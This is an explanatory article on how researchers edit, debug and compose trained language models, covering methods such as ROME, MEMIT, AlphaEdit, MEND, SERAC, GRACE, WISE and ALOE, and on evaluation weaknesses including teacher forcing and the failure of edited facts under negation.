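# Editing, debugging and composing foundation models from pre-trained parts

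## What does it mean to edit, debug or compose a trained model?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report whose examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. After training, such a model may give an outdated answer, show an unwanted habit or lack an ability that someone needs. To fix these problems, developers can edit, debug or compose the model instead of training a new one from scratch. Editing changes one fact or behaviour. Debugging traces an unwanted behaviour to its internal cause and repairs it. Composing joins the model to other trained models or parts.

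### Inside a trained model

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. A procedure called gradient descent sets them by measuring how far the model's output is from the desired one, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeating this over a vast number of examples. Nobody types in a fact or a rule. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

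Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer updates this vector, called the token's hidden state, in two steps. First, the attention step brings in information from the current position and all earlier ones, so that in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" the hidden state at "of" can pick up information from "Eiffel Tower". Then the feed-forward block processes each position separately. Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, and many editing methods target them.

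Neither step overwrites the hidden state. Each adds something to it, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the whole update in one line, leaving out some housekeeping operations:

*new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output*

The hidden state at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token. The research series Transformer Circuits Thread describes each layer as "reading" from the stream and "writing" back to it by addition. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that the stream is the only channel between components in different layers and at different positions. A change to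 what one layer writes can therefore affect every later layer.

### Why retraining is a poor way to fix one fault

The usual way to adapt a foundation model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. Fine-tuning works well for teaching a task but is poorly suited to correcting a single wrong answer. Gradient descent ordinarily changes all the weights at once, so training on a small set of corrections can also change the model's answers to questions outside that set.

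Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning a new fact into GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, affects its other answers. They fine-tuned only the part of the network that an editing method had picked out, and trained in one new fact at a time from a collection of deliberately false statements. The new answer appeared 99.9% of the time, but only about 1% of the answers that should have stayed the same did. On a second collection of questions the two figures were 55% and 37%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. GPT-J is also small and old by now, and a more careful fine-tuning recipe would surely do better. But the experiment shows that a correction can almost always produce the new answer while changing most of the answers it should have left alone.

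Retraining from scratch avoids that problem but costs much more. Estimates of the cost of training GPT-3, a 2020 model, ran to millions of dollars, and the new model would have faults of its own. By comparison, Yao and colleagues timed edits to GPT-J with ROME, an editing method that computes a weight change by formula. On two graphics processors, ten edits took 147 seconds on one collection of facts and 183 seconds on another. Preparing a model for these edits can take hours or days but needs to be done only once.

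### Three operations and four tests

Editing a model means making a small, targeted change to its behavior, knowing beforehand what the new behavior should be. For example, if a company's chat assistant still names last year's chief executive, an edit would change that answer and leave the rest of the assistant's behavior unchanged.

Debugging starts from a symptom. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. A user of such a model might notice only that it does badly on fish under water. To debug it, an engineer would have to find the internal dependence on fingers, remove or weaken it, and then check that the model now recognises fish without hands in the picture and still recognises fish with them. Changing the model so that it labels one underwater photograph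 correctly would be an edit, and would leave the dependence on fingers in place.

Composing a model means building it from parts that are already trained. For example, one team might train a general language model, and another might train a small add-on that lets it handle Welsh. Engineers can then attach the add-on to the model. A separately trained part like this is called a module. Engineers can also merge whole models by combining their weights into one model of the same size.

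Editing has the most settled definition of success of the three. Yao and colleagues start from a question and the new answer it should receive. They call the set of inputs whose answers should change as a result the editing scope. The edited model should give the new answer for inputs within this scope and behave exactly as before on all others. Their running example changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan.

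| Test | What the tester measures | The Humphrey example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the target answer appears for the edited question | "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" now gives Michigan |
| Generalization | How often it appears when the question is rephrased | "Where did Watts Humphrey go to university?" also gives Michigan |
| Locality | How often answers outside the scope match the unedited model's | Questions about other people's universities get the same answers as before |
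| Portability | How often the model gets the consequences right | Asked which city he lived in as a student, the model gives Ann Arbor and no longer Dublin |

Portability is the newest of the four, and Yao and colleagues added it because rephrased questions often differ from the original by only a few words. They tested three kinds of consequence: whether the new fact holds when the question uses another name for the same subject, whether it holds in reverse, and whether the model can use it as a step in answering another question. For the last kind, they kept only questions where the unedited model could already supply the linking fact, here the location of the University of Michigan. Since the model already had that fact, a wrong answer points to a failure to connect it with the new one.

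The extra test, portability, can reveal failures that the other tests miss. SERAC, a method that stores edits outside the model and passes matching questions to a second model, scored about 90% or better on reliability, generalization and locality with GPT-J, but below 18% on every kind of portability question.

None of these tests measures whether the model's answers are true. The editor chooses the target answer, and locality compares the edited model with the old one, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answers about other facts gets full marks for locality. The designers of the benchmark also have to decide which other answers an edit should change. If an edit says that Humphrey studied at Michigan, for example, they must decide whether the model should also change its answer about who taught him. Portability rewards an edit for spreading to other answers and locality penalises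 it for doing so, so the score depends on where the designers drew the line between them.

### Mechanisms, features and circuits

In debugging, a mechanism is the internal computation that produces a given behaviour, and the search for mechanisms is called mechanistic interpretability. For example, researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and understood only afterwards how it computed its answers. It used a method built on Fourier transforms, which convert numbers into waves, rather than the method a person would use.

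A feature is a direction or pattern in the model's internal activity that represents something recognisable, such as a language or a place. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, prefer a broader definition, in which a feature is a unit of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors, whether or not a person would recognise it. If a model's units do not match human concepts, an engineer looking for "the honesty feature" may find only a rough approximation. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

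A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a mechanism. Bereska and Gavves define it as a part of the network made up of features and the weights that link them. Features can overlap because networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

### Where the hope comes from

*Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, an opinion piece by Colin Raffel in Communications of the ACM, gives the most explicit plan for treating models like software. Raffel complains that developers release a pre-trained model and then never update it, and people use it as it is until a better one comes along. He contrasts this with the programming language Python, which would lack sets, Unicode and thousands of bug fixes if it had never been updated after its first release.

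Raffel looks for machine-learning counterparts to the practices of open-source programmers. Programmers exchange small patches, but ordinary training changes every weight, so contributors to a model would need methods that change only a few weights, or small trainable add-ons called adapters. The nearest equivalent to merging several programmers' work is averaging the weights that different contributors have produced, though he notes that this can hurt performance when they trained on different kinds of data. Version numbers would show how much a release might change the model. A "patch" release would alter a few parameters without making the model noticeably worse on the tasks it supports, while a "major" release could replace it entirely. In the long run, a core language model might accept modules for a new language or for looking things up in Wikipedia, each with a list of the model versions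 it works with.

Raffel acknowledges that the analogy between models and programs is weakest in testing. A program passes or fails its tests, but a model has to be judged acceptable for some purpose, and checking one proposed change could mean fine-tuning and evaluating the model on dozens of tasks. Raffel also wants to move power away from the few large companies that can afford to train these models.

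Bommasani and colleagues expressed a related hope, which they approached through understanding models. A few foundation models underlie a great many applications, so every adapted version inherits the original's defects, but one improvement to the original can also benefit them all. How widely an improvement spreads depends on whether the model uses one set of general mechanisms, "algorithmic building blocks", for all its tasks or is closer to a collection of separate experts sharing a single set of weights. Their interpretability section leaves this question open, though they doubted that the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with those it uses to translate English into French.

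Addition is their example of why shared mechanisms would be useful. Suppose researchers work out how a model adds two numbers. They can then check whether the model uses the same mechanism as an intermediate step in solving a word problem. If it does, they have explained part of a harder ability with a mechanism they already understood, and have better grounds for predicting what the model will do next. If it doesn't, they have to investigate each ability and each adapted version of the model separately, and a repair made in one place may have no effect elsewhere.

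### Four claims

Put together, the hope amounts to four claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

1. Researchers can identify the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.
2. They can change one mechanism in isolation, leaving the rest as it was.
3. Engineers can combine trained parts and predict how the combination will behave.
4. Systems built or repaired in this way are more reliable, and they lower the risk to society.

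The first claim has the most support so far. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that researchers can identify, test and modify at least some mechanisms. It leaves open whether the techniques scale from narrow behaviours to the most capable models, and how small circuits combine into abilities such as planning. Sharkey and colleagues are cautious about the second claim. They expect editing a piece of knowledge to be harder than deleting it, and they acknowledge that knowledge and abilities may sit in large, overlapping mechanisms, which would leave no separate part to take out.

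The third claim does not strictly depend on the first two. An engineer can average two models, or attach a module, without knowing what happens inside either. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* says modules have practical appeal because, if someone discovers that one learned from private or copyrighted data, its owner could remove it without retraining the whole model. The article adds that confirming such benefits still requires substantial research.

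The fourth claim combines two claims, one about reliability and one about risk. A tool that makes a model do what its owner wants more dependably makes it more reliable, but whether that lowers the risk depends on the owner. Yao and colleagues warn that someone with bad intentions could edit a model to produce harmful output. Bommasani and colleagues worried that companies would exaggerate small advances in interpretability to justify continuing to use models that nobody understands.

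### Weights have no declared interfaces

The comparison between trained models and software is weakest where parts connect. A programmer who writes a function declares its inputs and outputs. Other code calls the function through that declaration, so the programmer can rewrite the inside as long as the declaration still holds. This makes it reasonable to repair one part of a large program without rereading all of it.

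A trained network has no such declarations. Its architecture has visible parts (neurons, attention heads, layers), but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that the learned computations do not follow those boundaries. Individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. All the components also share the residual stream, so a later layer may have come to depend on any regularity in what an earlier one writes, including those no engineer has noticed. There is no list of these dependencies to check before making a change.

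A model does have a limited interface. A module can plug into the residual stream because the stream has a fixed width and everything enters it by addition. This guarantees that the numbers fit, but not that the rest of the model can use what the module writes. Raffel's version numbers are meant to fill this gap by defining compatibility as continued performance on a list of tasks. That definition covers only the listed tasks, whereas a programmer's interface declaration also covers uses that nobody has tried yet. Weights currently have no equivalent of such a declaration.

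## How does a method change one fact in a model's weights?

A model's weights don't come with a description of how facts are stored, so editing a fact requires a guess. Locate-then-edit methods find the layer thought to hold a fact and rewrite its weights by a formula. They rely on the assumption that one matrix in each feed-forward block works like a lookup table, taking in a vector that identifies a subject and returning a vector that carries information about that subject. Changing a fact would then mean changing the output for one input. But any change to the matrix also changes its output for other inputs, and editing methods differ mainly in how they deal with this.

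### The feed-forward block as a store

A feed-forward block has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix and the function turn a token's hidden state into a vector called the key, *k*. The key is typically four times as long as the hidden state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The second matrix, *W*, turns the key into a value, *v = Wk*, which the block adds to the residual stream.

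The comparison with a store comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each entry of the long vector as a separate memory. An entry is large when the input text matches a particular pattern. Each entry has its own vector of weights in the second matrix, and this vector favours the words likely to follow that pattern. The block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its entry.

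Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a looser view from 1970s work on associative memory. They treat the whole matrix *W* as holding many key-value pairs. *W* is set so that *Wk* comes as close as possible to the right *v* across all of them. The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle then has no neuron of its own, and its pair is stored in the same numbers as every other pair. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), replaces one pair.

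### Causal tracing picks the layer

ROME edits one of a model's dozens of feed-forward blocks. To choose which one, Meng and colleagues start from a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", and run it three times. In the clean run, they record the hidden state at every token and every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one recorded state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state matters for recalling the fact. They call the size of the recovery the state's indirect effect.

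They averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected just before the answer. More surprisingly, restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

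Meng and colleagues tested whether the feed-forward blocks caused this effect by repeating the restoration while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, but holding attention fixed instead caused no similar loss. They concluded that middle feed-forward blocks recall information about a subject as the model processes the end of its name. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could store any fact equally well, which is why ROME edits only one.

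Editors use a preset layer instead of tracing each fact before changing it. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), ROME's default for GPT-J is layer 6, which comes from tracing results averaged over many facts. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgments, skipped tracing and used the default layer in EasyEdit, a library of editing software. So "locate" here means finding where a model tends to recall facts in general. Researchers dispute whether tracing finds the best layer to edit.

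### ROME writes one pair

Suppose an editor wants a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME needs a key *k\** that represents the Space Needle and a value *v\** that leads the model to answer "Paris".

To compute the key, ROME runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the vectors that enter *W* at the last token of the name. The texts begin with different random sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, so the average depends mostly on the name.

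ROME finds the value by running gradient descent on a vector, without changing any weights yet. It replaces the block's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector until "Paris" becomes a likely answer. The objective also penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

ROME then looks for a new matrix *W′* that gives exactly *v\** for *k\** and disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible. The answer is a formula:

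*W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)*

Here *C* is the uncentred covariance of ordinary keys, the sum of *kkᵀ* over many keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. It measures how strongly ordinary keys point along each direction. The derivation assumes that training left *W* as the best fit to its existing pairs. A change *Δ* shifts the output for an ordinary key *k* by *Δk*. Minimising the sum of the squared shifts, subject to *Δk\* = v\* − Wk\**, gives *ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ*, and multiplying by *C⁻¹* gives the update.

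For any incoming key *k*, the output shifts by *Λ* times the number *(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk*. That number measures how much *k* overlaps with the edited key, with less weight on directions that ordinary keys use a lot. The edit is called "rank-one" because every shift lies along *Λ* and only its size varies.

The key depends only on the subject and whatever comes before it, so the key at "Needle" is the same whether the sentence goes on to the tower's city or its architect. The edit therefore acts in every sentence about the Space Needle, and *v\** has to supply the new city without changing whatever else the block contributed about the tower. The edit also works in only one direction. "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" starts from a different subject, and Meng and colleagues note that changing that statement takes a second edit.

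### A worked edit

A layer whose keys and values each have two numbers can show the side effects. Let *W* be the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. Let *C* = diag(4, 1), as if the layer had received the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once. The edit should make the layer map *k\** = (1, 1) to *v\** = (1, 3).

1. The missing change is *v\* − Wk\** = (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2).
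2. Dividing by the covariance gives *C⁻¹k\** = (0.25, 1).
3. The overlap of that vector with *k\** is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
4. So *Λ* = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6).
5. The update *Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ*, written row by row, is [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]].

The new matrix is [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]], which maps (1, 1) to (1, 3) as required. But the common key (1, 0) now maps to (1, 0.4), a shift of 0.4, and the rare key (0, 1) maps to (0, 2.6), a shift of 1.6. Without the covariance, each would have shifted by 1. With the common key counted four times, the squared shifts add up to 3.2 with the covariance and 5 without it.

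The covariance cannot make both shifts disappear. The edited key (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a matrix maps a sum of keys to the sum of their outputs. The shifts of the two ordinary keys must therefore add up to the 2 that the edit needs, and the formula can only divide that total between them. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so a new key may lie largely in directions where other keys have only small components, and then the side effects can be small. But they are not zero unless the ordinary keys have no component in the edited direction.

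The formula also fails if *C* has no inverse. If no ordinary key had used the second direction, *C* would be diag(4, 0) and step 2 would divide by zero. Yao and colleagues gave this as the reason ROME and its successor MEMIT failed on OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model.

### MEMIT writes many pairs

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built on it, can write thousands together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME treats the new pair as a condition that the matrix must satisfy exactly. MEMIT only adds the new pairs to the list of things the matrix should fit as well as it can. This allows a single solution for a whole batch:

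*Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹*

The columns of *K₁* are the new keys, and *R* contains the difference between each target value and the current output. *C₀* is *λ* times the average of *kkᵀ* over ordinary keys, where *λ* sets the weight of old associations relative to new ones. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value for *λ*.

In the small example, with *C₀* = diag(4, 1), MEMIT's update is roughly [[0, 0], [0.22, 0.89]]. The outputs for both ordinary keys shift less than under ROME, but the output for the edited key is (1, 2.11), well short of the target (1, 3). Making *C₀* ten times smaller brings the edited key's output to (1, 2.85) but raises the other two shifts to 0.37 and 1.48, so a stronger edit also disturbs other outputs more.

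MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce at the end of the subject's name. MEMIT then updates layer 3 to supply a sixth of the change needed to reach that state, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. It runs the model again after updating each layer, because the update alters the keys that reach the next.

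The requests in a batch must not contradict each other, for example by giving one athlete two sports. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J take about nine hours, or roughly three seconds per fact.

### AlphaEdit protects chosen keys

ROME and MEMIT balance damage to old pairs against other goals. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) prevents this damage for a chosen set of keys. It collects keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and finds the directions that none of them use, called the null space. A projection matrix *P* removes every part of the update *Δ* that acts on the directions in use. If *K₀* holds the protected keys, then *ΔPK₀* = 0, so the layer gives exactly the same output for them as before. *P* does not depend on the edit, so it can be computed once and reused for all later edits.

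In the small example, suppose that the editor protects (1, 0). Only the second direction is free, so *P* = diag(0, 1), and the update that reaches the target is [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. The output for the key (1, 0) does not change, while the output for (0, 1) moves by 2, more than under ROME. This calculation omits the penalty term that Fang and colleagues add to keep updates small. With the penalty at the weight in their formula, the update is [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and the edit gets only halfway to the target.

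| Update in the small example | Shift of (1, 0) | Shift of (0, 1) | Shift of the edited key (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's formula without the covariance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ROME | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| MEMIT, with *C₀* = diag(4, 1) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| AlphaEdit without the penalty | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AlphaEdit with the penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the last number is the sum of the two before it, so the limit described above still applies to AlphaEdit. The method moves the whole disturbance onto keys outside the protected set. If the editor had protected both (1, 0) and (0, 1), no direction would have been free, so no edit would have been possible.

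Real keys rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free when the corresponding eigenvalue of *K₀K₀ᵀ*, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01. Although the guarantee is exact in the algebra, it is approximate in a working model, and it covers only facts whose keys resemble the Wikipedia sample. For sequential editing, in which the same model is edited repeatedly, AlphaEdit adds another term that discourages changes to the keys of earlier edits.

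### MEND learns what an edit should look like

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents MEND, which starts from the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning would make for one correction and trains small networks to turn it into a better one. MEND does not assume that *W* is a store of facts.

A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has a gradient of 100 million numbers, which is hard for another network to process directly. For a single token, though, the gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output, which together contain 20,000 numbers. MEND's networks take in these two vectors and output altered versions. MEND then changes the weights by the outer product of the altered vectors, multiplied by a learned step size.

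MEND trains its small networks on practice edits. After each one, it measures whether the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased question and how much the edit changed its output on an unrelated question, then adjusts the networks to improve both results. MEND is therefore trained directly for generalization and locality, whereas with ROME they depend largely on whether the key-value view is correct.

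MEND's drawback is that its editor must be trained first, separately for each base model. Training requires a collection of example edits and takes up to a day on one graphics processor for a model with more than ten billion parameters. The example edits all start from the unedited model, so after a long run of real edits, MEND is changing weights unlike those it trained on.

### Corrections that act only on some inputs

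Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a test that determines when a correction applies. Unlike a matrix, a test can respond to (1, 1) while ignoring both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), keeps a list of corrections in plain text. For each new question, a small classifier outside the base model estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each correction. If the highest estimate is below 0.5, the base model answers as usual. Otherwise, a second small model answers, with the question and the best-matching correction as its input. Corrections don't have to be question-and-answer pairs. For example, the correction "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative" changed a chatbot's replies about bananas from enthusiastic to negative.

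SERAC does not need access to the base model's weights, and the same trained editor can serve several models. But its classifier and second model need training on example edits, and the second model, which is smaller and less capable than the base model, answers any question that an edit covers. To keep corrections from interfering with each other, SERAC also retrieves only one per question, even when the question depends on two.

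GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), checks at one layer of the network whether an edit applies. For an input the model got wrong, it stores the hidden state entering that layer, a replacement output found by gradient descent, and a radius. When a later input produces a hidden state within that radius of the stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement for the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer works as before.

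GRACE adjusts the radii as edits arrive. Suppose an existing entry and a new correction each have a radius of 1 and are 1.5 apart, so their regions would overlap. If both have the same target answer, GRACE enlarges the old entry's radius to cover the new case. If the answers differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed only 137 entries for 1,000 corrections to a question-answering model, but 1,341 for 1,392 corrected sentences in biographies, because almost every sentence had its own target. The method needs only the faulty input and the right answer, but it relies on rephrased questions being close to the original. A wider radius covers more rephrased questions but also more unrelated ones.

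*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains edits by gradient descent into a copy of the value matrix and leaves the original unchanged. For each input, it computes how much the outputs of the two matrices differ and uses the copy if the difference is above a threshold. Suppose the copy in the small example held ROME's edited matrix. The difference would be 0.4 for (1, 0), 1.6 for (0, 1) and 2 for (1, 1). Any threshold between 1.6 and 2 would then send the edited key, (1, 1), to the copy and both ordinary keys to the original matrix, which would remove the side effects.

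Real inputs don't separate this clearly without training, so WISE's training objective increases the difference for edited questions and reduces it for unrelated ones. Edits in a long sequence could still overwrite each other inside the copy, so Wang and colleagues split them into groups, train each group on a random subset of the weights in its own copy, and then merge the copies. If each group can change a fifth of the weights, two groups share about 4% of the weights. WISE needs the extra matrix, gradient training and a set of unrelated examples, and if it uses the original matrix for an edited question, the model gives the old answer.

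Plain retrieval stores new facts outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the input when a question comes, so the model itself doesn't change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) describes EREN, which keeps edits in a notebook and looks up the relevant notes, and an even simpler method that starts the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. Correcting a stored fact only requires rewriting a line of text. But every answer needs a search and a longer input, the search can miss the relevant fact, and the model may ignore the retrieved text. Yao and colleagues add that the inserted text can affect answers to unrelated questions. The correction also exists only in the operator's system, so someone who copies only the weights gets the old fact.

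### What the newer methods change

Most locate-then-edit methods of the past few years are versions of ROME and MEMIT. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes most of them with one objective, which is to choose a weight change *Δ* so that new keys give their new values and a sample of other keys keep their old ones. The paper places AlphaEdit in this family, along with more recent methods such as AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. These methods differ in the constraints they put on the update or in how they search for it, but they all still change a shared matrix. Liu and colleagues object that the objective rewards the new answer without including any case where similar words should lead to a different one. They report that the edited models kept giving the new answer when the question contained a "not".

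*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) refines WISE. It keeps several edited copies of the value matrix and checks how often each one gives wrong answers. When errors pass a limit, it deletes the worst copy and trains a new one on the failed cases. It also groups similar edits for training, and gives copies with lower training error more weight when it merges them. REPAIR maintains the copies better than WISE does, but it still relies on a copied matrix with a threshold.

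*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, September 2026) goes further by separating two things that ROME's formula determines together: which inputs an edit should act on and what it should write. Each edit gets an address vector and a write vector, and the layer's output becomes *Wh + Ug(h)*. The vector *h* is the input to the matrix *W* (the key, in ROME's terms), *U* holds the write vectors, and *g(h)* holds one gate per edit. A gate opens when the direction of *h* is close enough to that of the edit's address vector, and is otherwise exactly zero.

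In the small example, a gate with the address (1, 1) could open only when *h* lies within, say, 25 degrees of that direction. Both ordinary keys lie 45 degrees from it, so the gate would stay shut for them and write the full (0, 2) for the edited key.

Li and colleagues train the addresses on rephrased questions, unrelated prompts, and prompts about other facts concerning the same subject. For example, changing a person's birthplace should not alter the model's answer about their employer. ROME has no such training cases, and its key is the same for both questions if they begin with the person's name. ALOE's gates act on the states from which the model generates its answer, so they can also respond to the rest of the question.

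Gating changes the principle of locate-then-edit, because the update is no longer a fixed matrix. SERAC and GRACE already used gating in 2022, but ALOE adds a learned gate that is part of the layer, so the edited model runs without a separate classifier or store of corrections. Each edit adds two vectors to the layer, so storage grows with the number of edits. The gates are also too strict. In a test on 256 edits, they opened to an average of 0.86 for the original requests but only 0.06 for rephrased ones, so most rephrased questions still received the old answer.

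## Do edited facts hold up in ordinary use?

In ordinary use, a person asks a question in their own words and the model writes the whole answer itself. Many of the near-perfect scores in the editing literature come from an easier test, in which the evaluator shows the model part of the correct answer. Under stricter tests, edited models often misuse a new fact, and long sequences of edits ruin many of them. An October 2026 study of ordinary chat found better results, at least for single edits.

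### Scores that include part of the answer

When a model writes an answer token by token, an early mistake can make later tokens wrong too. Many evaluations prevent this with teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens and checks only whether it predicts the next one. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but the model would still begin with "Illinois". The evaluator replaces that with "Massachusetts", and the model then easily predicts "Institute of Technology". It gets three of the four words right, even though it would not have given this answer on its own.

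According to Liu and colleagues' summary of *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), some editing methods did far worse when the model wrote freely, without teacher forcing and without the evaluator cutting its output short.

Teacher forcing can inflate scores even for an unedited model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a widely used set of factual questions, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A second model judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer. Under teacher forcing, Llama predicted 37.6% of the reference tokens on questions it had answered incorrectly and 40.6% on those it had answered correctly, so the score barely separated the two groups. Requiring every token to match was no better. The model then scored about 0.5% on the questions it had answered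 correctly, because its wording differed from the reference, as "MIT" differs from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They let edited models write freely and had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge whether each answer meant the same as the target. Every method that changed parameters fell well short of the near-perfect results in earlier papers, even after a single edit.

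### A "not" makes little difference

Standard tests check that an edited model gives the new answer when it should, but they rarely check whether the model also gives it when a similarly worded prompt requires a different answer. For example, if an edit makes English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

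Liu and colleagues tried this with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on two models and four datasets. They made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100 and counted how often the model produced exactly the new answer. They also ran the experiment in reverse, editing the model with "is not English" and then asking what the language is. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages among the nine methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

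| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 75.6–86.4 |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 81.9–91.9 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 67.3–81.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 34.2–55.8 |

A good edit would score high in the first column and low in the other two. The last column perhaps shows the more serious failure, because telling a model that something is not true usually made it assert that it was.

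The result is unsurprising, because these methods act at the subject's name, before the model processes "is" or "is not". Later layers would have to use the "not" to suppress the new answer. Liu and colleagues argue that the methods find a shortcut from the name to the target word, much as an adversarial attack finds a small change to a picture that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

When the question contains "not", Wiki-Counterfact is plainly an exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On that dataset, the new answer was still more probable than the old one in 76–81% of cases, though the model seldom wrote it. The comparison also lacks an unedited model. Llama had little reason to write "English" about Darrieux before editing, so the edits almost certainly put the word there. But if the unedited model would have written "French"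 after "is not" just as readily, some of the fault lies in how the model handles negation, and editing only exposed it.

In a second experiment, which did not depend on negation, Liu and colleagues gave the edited models a full statement, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and asked whether it was true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT edits produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but called the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time. For Llama-3, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. The prompt told the model to act as a strict fact-checker, which may have made it more likely to reject a false claim. Still, "Is it true that ...?" is an ordinary question, and people who ask it would often get an answer that reflects the old fact.

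### Which consequences should follow?

Two earlier benchmarks focused on the consequences of an edit. RippleEdits (Cohen, Biran and colleagues) tested whether an edit also updates related facts, and MQuAKE (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by combining the edited fact with another. Editing methods generally did badly on both.

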